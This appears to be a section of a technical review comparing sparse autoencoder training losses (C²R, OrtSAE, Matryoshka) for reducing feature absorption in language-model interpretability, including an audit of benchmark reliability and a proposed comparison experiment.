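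### What the gate adds and what it misses

The forum post *toy models of feature absorption in saes* illustrates why a remedy should be selective. In its four-feature version of the parent and child example, the SAE distorted only the parent and child and recovered the two independent features perfectly. A penalty on every pair of latents would also have applied to the latents for those two features.

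Training can also change the gate. The SAE can lower the C²R loss by reducing the activations of similar latents or by moving their directions apart. The pressure to move directions apart is proportional to the norms, so it is strongest for latents that fire often or strongly. Jin and colleagues argue that this protects new and rare latents, which OrtSAE's uniform penalty might push away from a valid direction before they have settled. Their results fit this argument, with 4.61% of latents dead under OrtSAE, 0.90% under C²R and 0.06% under plain BatchTopK.

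Decoder cosine is a reasonable way to detect redundancy from splitting, but it is an imperfect sign that two latents belong to one concept. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and co-activation can vary independently even when an SAE reconstructs its inputs exactly. In their idealised model of a split, two latents have the same direction but never fire together, and the gate opens fully. Two latents can also fire in perfect proportion while having perpendicular directions. The gate then stays shut, so C²R would not merge them as halves of one concept.

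Real splits fall in between. Latents for lowercase l and capital L share the direction for the letter, but each has a separate component for its case, which lowers their cosine similarity. If the shared and separate components are equally long, the cosine similarity is 0.5 and the gate applies a quarter of the penalty. Turning the directions further apart would lower the loss without uniting the concept in one latent, unless another latent came to represent the letter.

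Batch size is a further limit, because the square-root rule holds only for latents that fire many times per batch. With 2,048 tokens per batch, a latent that fires on one token in 20,000 appears in about one batch in ten, nearly always only once, so its norm in that batch is usually the strength of a single activation. Over many batches, the norm then behaves like L1. If the tokens are drawn independently, splitting such a latent into five raises its expected norm by only about 2%, compared with 124% for a frequent one. For the rarest latents, C²R therefore loses most of its cross-input effect and depends on the gate.

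Jin and colleagues used the 26 first-letter features to test whether absorption is worse for rare features. Absorption was not higher for rare letters such as Q and X, and one of two correlation tests suggested it was slightly lower. We can learn little about C²R from this result, because they describe the tested SAE only as a BatchTopK SAE, and because even rare first letters are common compared with most latents in a large dictionary.

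### Five runs on Gemma

For the main experiments, Jin and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens of web text. They added C²R to BatchTopK, which OrtSAE and the Matryoshka SAE also build on. To save computation, they adopted OrtSAE's random chunks of 8,192 latents and its option of applying the penalty only every fifth step. With eight chunks, a latent shares a chunk with its nearest neighbour only about one time in eight. Otherwise, C²R pairs it with a less similar latent.

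They repeated the training with five random seeds at an average of 100 active latents per token. The table gives means with 95% confidence intervals:

| Measure | BatchTopK | OrtSAE | C²R | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.036 ± 0.007 |
| Split count | 1.096 ± 0.072 | 1.058 ± 0.022 | 1.038 ± 0.024 | 1.067 ± 0.036 |
| Composition | 0.333 | 0.104 | 0.099 | 0.187 |
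| Interpretability score | 0.931 ± 0.010 | 0.930 ± 0.008 | 0.931 ± 0.005 | 0.931 ± 0.012 |
| KL score | 0.9621 ± 0.0006 | 0.9615 ± 0.0006 | 0.9628 ± 0.0004 | 0.9597 ± 0.0008 |

C²R cuts absorption by about two-thirds relative to BatchTopK without lowering the KL score, and the drop is much larger than the uncertainty intervals. This is good evidence that the complete loss works as intended on first letters.

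The evidence that C²R improves on OrtSAE is weaker. OrtSAE resembles C²R without the norms, so comparing them is the closest the paper comes to testing the cross-input part. Their absorption rates differ by 0.016, and the intervals overlap considerably. With five runs each, a difference of that size could well be due to chance.

Jin and colleagues write that C²R has the best absorption in this experiment, but the Matryoshka SAE's absorption rate is little more than half of C²R's. Elsewhere they acknowledge the Matryoshka SAE's lead but set it aside because that SAE reconstructs less well. Whether that is fair depends on how one reads the KL scores. They differ by only 0.003, but both are close to the maximum of 1, and the Matryoshka SAE leaves about 8% more divergence uncorrected than C²R does. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a similar tradeoff in the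 original Matryoshka experiments on the same model, where absorption fell from 0.49 to 0.05 and explained variance fell by two percentage points.

BatchTopK rarely split a letter across latents, so C²R had little room to improve. The split count is an average over 26 letters, so BatchTopK's 1.096 means two or three extra latents across the whole alphabet, and C²R's 1.038 means one. The intervals overlap here too. A method designed to gather each concept into one latent should be tested on harder cases, such as topics that BatchTopK divides among dozens of latents.

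The unchanged interpretability score is based on 128 latents per SAE. The judging model, GPT-5-mini, gave the same answers as three human annotators 97.3% of the time. Adding C²R also made little difference on RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether latents can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's continent, without changing others.

Jin and colleagues could also have used their five runs to check whether the same latents come back each time, but they compare only the average scores of those runs. Suvorikova and colleagues mention C²R alongside work on consistency between runs, although C²R trains for consistency between inputs in one run.

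### Other models and training data

Further runs varied the layer, the amount and kind of text, and the model. These are the absorption rates:

| Setting | BatchTopK | OrtSAE | C²R | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.109 | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, 1 billion tokens | 0.215 | 0.106 | 0.065 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, The Pile | 0.192 | 0.063 | 0.040 | 0.016 |
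| Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.041 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 20 | 0.0074 | 0.0034 | 0.0018 | 0.0032 |

The Pile is a mixed collection of academic, web, literary and conversational text. C²R has less absorption than OrtSAE in every row, and less than half as much on Llama-3-8B. Together, these results are stronger evidence of a real advantage than the five seeds alone. Some of the advantage may come from a stronger penalty, because Jin and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not harm reconstruction and report no similar search for OrtSAE's weight. C²R's decoder directions were also less similar to one another than OrtSAE's in all five settings, as a stronger penalty would produce.

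Matryoshka has the lowest absorption rate in every row but the last. Jin and colleagues claim that C²R has the lowest absorption on both 8B models, but this is true only on Qwen3-8B, where even BatchTopK's rate is below 1%. Matryoshka's low absorption does not always come with a loss of accuracy. On layer 20 of Gemma, it has the same KL score as C²R, 0.9727, and both are slightly above BatchTopK. On Qwen3-8B, both are slightly less accurate than BatchTopK, with KL scores of 0.9874 for C²R and 0.9870 for Matryoshka against 0.9889 for BatchTopK.

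C²R also reduced absorption when Jin and colleagues added it to other designs on layer 12 of Gemma. With plain TopK, absorption fell from 0.268 to 0.075. With AbsTopK, which lets activations be negative and keeps the largest in absolute value, it fell from 0.141 to 0.085. With OrtSAE, it fell only from 0.061 to 0.052, as one would expect if the C²R and OrtSAE penalties have mostly the same effect.

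On spurious correlation removal, C²R scored 0.105, compared with 0.035 for BatchTopK, 0.086 for OrtSAE and 0.117 for Matryoshka. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether switching off latents chosen for one class affects only the classifier for that class. On TPP, C²R scored 0.023, compared with less than 0.01 for both BatchTopK and OrtSAE and 0.037 for Matryoshka. Researchers dispute how reliable these two tests are, so the scores add only modest support.

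### A stronger penalty, or one without the gate

Jin and colleagues tried five values of λ and two versions of the loss with a part removed. The first of these versions applies the penalty to all pairs of latents instead of nearest neighbours. The second keeps the neighbours but drops the cosine gate, so that every latent pays for its norm in full. All of these SAEs were trained on layer 12 of Gemma:

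| Training | KL score | Interpretability score | Composition | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.960 | 0.920 | 0.332 | 0.199 |
| C²R, λ = 0.1 | 0.963 | 0.929 | 0.294 | 0.193 |
| C²R, λ = 0.5 | 0.964 | 0.950 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| C²R, λ = 1 | 0.963 | 0.941 | 0.168 | 0.135 |
| C²R, λ = 5 (default) | 0.963 | 0.924 | 0.099 | 0.059 |
| C²R, λ = 10 | 0.952 | 0.917 | 0.078 | 0.043 |
| All pairs of latents | 0.944 | 0.949 | 0.566 | 0.026 |
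| No cosine gate | 0.844 | 0.987 | 0.433 | 0.052 |

Absorption falls steadily as λ rises, which is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a single comparison with BatchTopK. At λ = 10, reconstruction starts to worsen, and the KL score drops below that of Matryoshka, which also has less absorption. The split count varies between 1.04 and 1.12 without a trend.

Without the gate, the SAE has the best interpretability score in the table but by far the worst KL score, so choosing between these SAEs by interpretability alone would select the one that distorts the language model's predictions most. One likely reason is that the interpretability score is computed for one latent at a time. If the penalty leaves an SAE with fewer, simpler latents, each may be easy to describe even though together they miss much of what the language model represents.

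The ungated version's decoder directions became more similar to one another than BatchTopK's did, which confirms that the norms alone do not make latents perpendicular. Yet absorption fell to 0.052. This drop could be the consolidating effect that the Minkowski argument predicts. It could also be a symptom of the damage, because the penalty weighs most heavily on each activation of a rare latent, and a word-specific latent that has stopped firing cannot absorb anything. Jin and colleagues did not include a version that kept the gate but blocked training from changing the cosine. Such a version would separate the pressure on activations from the pressure on directions.

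### Gathering within groups and spreading between them

The sum of column norms predates C²R. Statisticians call it group sparsity, or the L2,1 norm, and use it to set whole columns of a matrix to zero. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) pair it with exclusive sparsity, a term that does the opposite. Their SAEs take activations from a model that processes both images and text. In such SAEs, a latent for a park bench may also fire on patches of the grass around it.

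They first divide each image into regions, grouping patches that lie close together and that the model's attention mechanism links. For each latent and region, they then take the norm of the latent's activations over the patches in the region. The group term adds up these norms. Suppose a region has nine patches and a latent is on or off in each. One latent that covers the region costs 3, while three latents that cover three patches each cost 5.2 in total, so the term favours one latent per region. The exclusive term adds up a latent's norms over all the regions of the image and squares the result:

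(Σ s_g)² = Σ s_g² + Σ s_g s_h, with the last sum over g ≠ h

Here s_g is the latent's norm in region g. The last part, summed over latents, is the plain overlap between different regions. The method thus consolidates latents within a region and penalises latents shared between regions. Which of these applies depends on how the image is divided, whereas in C²R it depends on the cosine of two decoder directions.

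On layer 15 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average intersection over union between a latent's active patches and its best-fitting region rose from 0.516 to 0.594, while explained variance stayed above 0.99. Some gain was almost certain, because the test regions come from the same grouping method as those in the training loss. Latents shared by images and text also became more consistent in the texts that activate them, which is stronger evidence because the two terms apply only to image patches. The exclusive term still has false negatives, as other overlap penalties do. For example, two benches in separate regions of a photograph should share a latent, but the loss discourages this.

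### The limitations that Jin and colleagues acknowledge

Jin and colleagues describe their guarantee as conditional and leave an unconditional one as an open problem. They have not tested C²R on models larger than 8 billion parameters or on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. Their interpretability scores depend on a proprietary judge, which makes them harder to reproduce. However, scores from the larger GPT-5 correlated with the original ones at 0.81 or more for every method.

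The most important limitation for the features themselves is that C²R may suppress real distinctions between features with moderately similar directions. The "queen" and "king" features in the previous section had a cosine of 0.5, so the gate would apply a quarter of the full penalty to latents that represent them accurately. The SAE could lower that penalty by moving their directions further apart, by weakening both latents, or by using a third latent for the part they share, even if the model has no general feature for royalty. Jin and colleagues point out that over 99% of C²R's latents remain in use, which rules out a collapse of the dictionary but doesn't show that the latents point in the right directions.

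## How could one tell whether features have improved?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's latents against. Researchers therefore judge latents indirectly, and "better features" can mean at least five things:

- Recovery: when a researcher builds artificial data from chosen features, the latents match those features.
- Faithful explanation: a written description of a latent predicts where it fires, including on new text.
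- Precise intervention: changing one latent changes one property of the model's output and leaves the rest alone.
- Reproducibility: training again from other random weights yields the same latents.
- Usefulness: the latents help with a task more than a method without an SAE would.

An SAE can meet one of these standards and fail another. If it absorbs the same parent feature in every run, for example, its latents are reproducible but wrong. A loss can also lower the quantity it penalises without meeting any of them, as cases from earlier sections show:

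| Loss | What falls | How it can fall without better features |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap penalty | A latent's contribution to overlap, by half | Two half-strength copies replace the latent |
| Self-paired contrastive loss | The loss, from 0.34 to 0.05 | Every latent fires √2 times as strongly |
| Decorrelation | Squared correlation, from 0.158 to 0.013 | The child latent absorbs the parent's direction |
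| Orthogonality | Cosine between directions, from 0.5 to 0 | A third latent takes the shared part of two separate features |
| C²R | The gated sum of norms | Accurate latents for two similar features turn their directions apart |

### Gains that do not carry over

In most early papers on SAE design, researchers judged progress by reconstruction and sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues compared over 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that gains on such proxy measures do not reliably carry over to practical performance. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than other designs on these proxies but much better on tests of disentanglement, and their advantage grew with SAE size.

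So slightly worse or unchanged reconstruction is only weak evidence about whether a cross-input loss has improved the features. But the tests of disentanglement are also proxies for features that nobody can observe. These tests include SCR and TPP, on which several of the losses discussed so far appeared to do well.

### An audit of the benchmark

David Chanin, who led the original study of absorption, audited six of the suite's evaluations in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. He first tested for noise by running each evaluation five times on one public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the evaluation's random seed. If the five scores have standard deviation s, two single scores must differ by about 3.93s for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The factor 3.93 is √2, because both scores are noisy, times 2.78, the critical t value when s is estimated from five runs.

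| Measure | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, disentanglement score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability, 1,000 latents | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, ten latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.04 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

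The sae-probes test trains small classifiers on 113 datasets, while the suite's older probing test uses five. For SCR and TPP, the number of latents is the number that the test switches off. With ten latents, TPP's smallest reliable difference is larger than its average score. These thresholds account only for noise in the evaluation, and retraining the SAE would add more noise.

The second test asked whether the scores track the truth. Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents on *SynthSAEBench* data, where the true features are known. Most of the 16,384 features form 128 trees, in which a child can occur only with its parent. He ranked the SAEs by two ground-truth scores:

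- GT-MCC pairs decoder directions with true directions one to one and averages the cosines.
- GT-F1 matches each latent to the feature it correlates with best, then computes how accurately it fires for that feature.

Probing tracked GT-MCC well, with a rank correlation of 0.87 when the classifiers used 16 latents to detect combinations of features. With ten latents, TPP's correlation with GT-MCC was −0.03. SCR's was 0.65 with ten latents but −0.64 with 500, where better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with ten latents, 11 of the 35 SAEs scored higher on SCR than an oracle that had the exact features. On artificial data whose features fired 1.5 times as often, SCR's correlation with GT-MCC was −0.10 when using ten latents, although that figure comes from only five SAEs.

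For the third test, Chanin saved SAEs at intervals during training on Gemma-2-2B and scored each version. With 500 latents, both SCR and TPP fell as training continued. SCR also fell with ten latents for both BatchTopK SAEs. A second set had four Matryoshka variants, each trained from three seeds. On SCR and TPP with ten latents, the best variant was different for each seed. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between variants that were clearly larger than noise. Four of these were basic measures such as reconstruction error, and the other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's disentanglement score.

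Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP. The falling scores are the weaker part of his case, because they count against a measure only if longer training improves the features. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy model, training moved an SAE away from the correct features when too few latents could fire. The comparison with known features doesn't assume that longer training improves features, and it is enough to make both scores poor evidence.

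In another check from the audit, Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder so that every latent added another latent's direction. RAVEL's disentanglement score dropped from 0.697 to 0.290, but the automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790 and the sae-probes score at 0.881, because both depend only on when latents fire. This matters for any loss that acts on decoder directions. An SAE with random weights reached 0.694 on automated interpretability, so a score that looks high may be only slightly better than one from random weights.

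### Results that the audit weakens

OrtSAE's gain on SCR is the result most open to doubt. On Gemma it was 0.014, less than half the smallest reliable difference with ten latents. The gain of 0.048 on Llama is harder to attribute to noise, but it shows improvement only if SCR measures the right thing. The same condition applies to C²R's gains on SCR and TPP, and to the even higher scores of the Matryoshka SAEs it was compared with.

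Small differences in interpretability scores are also weak evidence of improvement. When Chanin scored 200 latents instead of 1,000, the standard deviation rose to 0.010, so the smallest reliable difference is 0.04 or more. Jin and colleagues scored 128 latents, so the gain of 0.03 at one moderate setting of C²R could be noise.

Orthogonality penalties and C²R both made little difference to automated interpretability. OrtSAE also made little difference to probing, and C²R made little difference to RAVEL. The audit rates all three measures as fairly reliable. The methods' clear gains were on measures that the audit rejects and on absorption, which it did not test, so the absorption results stand but without its support.

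### Scores that reward distinct activations

The usual interpretability score depends on both the latent and the language model that writes its description. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* reports weak agreement about which benchmarks to use. It proposes scores that don't require a written description and compares them with human ratings.

Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, remove the language-model judge altogether. They had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of short stories on 1,000 subjects, with one story describing the subject and the other its opposite. For "computer", one story features an all-powerful machine and the other a device that cannot add two numbers. Let V₁ and V₂ be the average codes over the tokens of the two stories, and let M be the average of V₁ + V₂ over all pairs. The two scores are

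contrastive score = max |V₁ − V₂|

independence score = max |V₁ + V₂ − M|

where the maximum runs over latents. The first is high if some latent responds very differently to the two stories, and the second if some latent responds to this subject unusually strongly or weakly. "Independence" here has nothing to do with statistical independence, since an exact copy of a latent would leave the score unchanged.

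The final score adds the two and subtracts 0.25 times a sparsity term. On 48 SAEs, it ordered 77.3% of pairs the same way as SAEBench's interpretability score, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Without the sparsity term, the figures were 70.1% and 0.55. Gulko and colleagues chose the weight to maximise agreement on these SAEs, so agreement on new ones may be lower. SAEBench's score is also an imperfect standard, because it cannot detect a shuffled decoder.

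Gulko and colleagues rescale the differences to a common range before taking the maximum, but it is unclear how. If they rescaled each list of differences to run from 0 to 1, every maximum would be 1, yet their worked example has scores of 109 and 196.

Would such a score favour an SAE trained to have distinct activations? In the running example it favours absorption. Suppose that every token of one story has both parent and child, every token of the other has only the parent, and the dataset average follows the usual frequencies. Before any rescaling, the scores are:

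| | Correct code | Absorbed code |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive score | 1 | 1.41 |
| Independence score | 1.5 | 1.27 |
| Sum | 2.5 | 2.69 |

The absorbed child latent differs more between the stories because it fires at √2 instead of 1. Stronger activations alone would also raise both scores, unless the rescaling prevents it. CSR's self-paired loss rewards stronger activations, so a contrastive SAE could score higher on CE-Bench for the same reason that its training loss fell.

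A newer measure has the opposite bias. For each pair of images that activate a given latent, Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, divide the number of latents active on both images by the number active on either, then average over pairs. A latent for bird wings should score well because its images also share latents for beaks and feathers. On SAEs for the image model DINOv3, the score mostly agreed with an older measure based on image similarity, with rank correlations above 0.75 for 16 of 18 SAEs.

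An overlap penalty pushes this score down, while duplicating latents raises it. If two images each activate two latents and share one, they score 1/3. Replacing the shared latent with two copies raises the score to 1/2. Neither this measure nor CE-Bench is a fair test of a loss that trains how much inputs share latents.

### Dependence on the random seed

Reproducibility is easier to judge without favouring a particular loss. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the initial weights. To compare two SAEs, they paired each latent with exactly one counterpart so as to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using encoder rows and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same counterpart and both cosine similarities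 were at least 0.7.

By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Many of the unmatched latents were still easy to describe, so being easy to describe is not evidence that another run would find the same latent. SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more of their features than TopK SAEs did.

A loss could reduce absorption and still leave the latents as dependent on the random seed as before. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained from different seeds agree less when more latents may fire, and agree more after longer training. They point out that absorption becomes rarer with more active latents and more common with longer training, so it moves in the opposite direction to seed dependence.

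In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 to study which latents fail to recur across runs. For each latent, they calculated the share of the other runs that contained a similar one. The average was about 75%, but most latents recurred in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones fired less often and mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing unstable latents did less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed.

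The directions of the unstable latents lay mostly in a smaller region of activation space. The same region appeared in every run even though its individual latents did not, so the unstable latents were not just noise. In artificial data with features confined to such a region, SAEs recovered the region but not the features. A loss that prefers some sets of directions over others could increase reproducibility here, but it might do so by always choosing the same arbitrary set. Agreement between seeds therefore can't replace testing whether the SAE recovers the features.

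More training data also affects agreement. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's criterion for a shared feature:

| Tokens | BatchTopK: features shared with the reference | ReLU: features shared with the reference |
|---|---|---|
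| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

All of these SAEs were trained on Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction at the smaller budgets was already close to the reference. Probing and TPP scores changed little, and absorption was often lower with less data. SAEs can evidently reach similar benchmark scores with mostly different latents.

Even these percentages may be too high for independent runs. Ghosh and colleagues show three matched pairs of latents, and in two of them the latent has the same index in both SAEs. This would be extremely unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about earlier comparisons of public SAEs that shared a seed.

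### An experiment to compare the losses

The existing papers use different models, layers, penalty weights and scores, so their results cannot be used to rank the losses. A decisive comparison would need two stages, first on artificial data and then on a language model.

*SynthSAEBench* is a good starting point because it has hierarchy and uneven frequencies. However, its feature directions are random and therefore close to perpendicular, which gives orthogonality penalties an advantage. In the version that Chanin used, features from different trees also occur independently, which suits decorrelation. The data should include a difficult case for each loss:

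- pairs of features from different trees that often occur together;
- pairs of features whose true directions have a cosine of 0.5;
- features that persist over many consecutive inputs, some with a child that also persists;
- a few features that occur on a large share of inputs.

The experiment would compare BatchTopK alone with five versions that add one loss each: squared firing rates as the overlap penalty, a contrastive loss on neighbouring inputs, decorrelation, OrtSAE's penalty and C²R. C²R needs a second version with the cosine gate fixed during training. The comparison should also include a Matryoshka SAE, since it usually has the least absorption.

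All SAEs would have the same dictionary size and the same mean L0. Reconstruction is harder to match because each penalty reduces accuracy somewhat. One solution is to give every loss the same number of tuning runs and use the largest penalty weight that keeps explained variance within 0.01 of the baseline. The researchers should repeat the comparison with L0 below, at and above the true number of features per input, because setting L0 too low is enough on its own to mix features.

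Both ground-truth scores are necessary, as the running example shows. The last row assumes that five latents with the parent's direction divide its cases evenly, alongside a correct child latent:

| Code | GT-MCC | GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 |
| Absorbed | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Parent split five ways | 1 | 0.44 |

GT-MCC doesn't reflect the split here because each feature still has one good direction, and the four spare latents don't count toward the score. In a dictionary with fewer latents than features, the spare latents would lower the score.

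On the language model, the outcomes should be absorption of first letters and of topics that last a whole passage, sae-probes, RAVEL's disentanglement score, and the share of latents that recur across seeds. They should not include SCR or TPP. The researchers need to name these outcomes in advance, because with 34 scores and a 5% threshold, one or two would favour a useless loss by chance.

The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the difference to be detected. If the intervals Jin and colleagues report are standard ones, absorption has a standard deviation of about 0.016 between runs. Two or three seeds would then be enough to confirm that C²R has less absorption than BatchTopK, but detecting the gap of 0.016 between C²R and OrtSAE 80% of the time would take about 16 runs of each. By Chanin's figures, training an SAE with 32,768 latents on 300 million tokens takes about three hours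 on one H100 GPU. Training eight versions with 16 seeds each would take roughly 400 hours, less than he estimates for the evaluations in his audit.

The calculations in earlier sections predict how each loss could fail, which makes it possible to say beforehand what would count as success:

| Loss | Result in its favour | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap penalty | Merged latents separate, and common features keep one latent each | Common features divide among more latents |
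| Contrastive loss on neighbours | Better recovery of persistent features, with no loss on brief ones | More absorption where parent and child both persist |
| Decorrelation | Fewer duplicates, while features that occur together keep accurate latents | Latents are less correlated than the true features, and GT-F1 falls |
| Orthogonality | Less absorption, even among features with similar true directions | Extra latents appear for the shared part of two such features |
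| C²R | Less absorption than with orthogonality alone, including when the gate is fixed | No advantage over orthogonality once decoder directions are equally dissimilar |

If a loss recovers the artificial features better but changes nothing on the language model, it probably addresses a problem that the artificial data exaggerate. If it reduces absorption on the language model but leaves GT-F1 flat on artificial data, it more likely suits the first-letter test than improves the features in general. A loss that passes both stages is worth adding only if it also beats the Matryoshka SAE at equal reconstruction.
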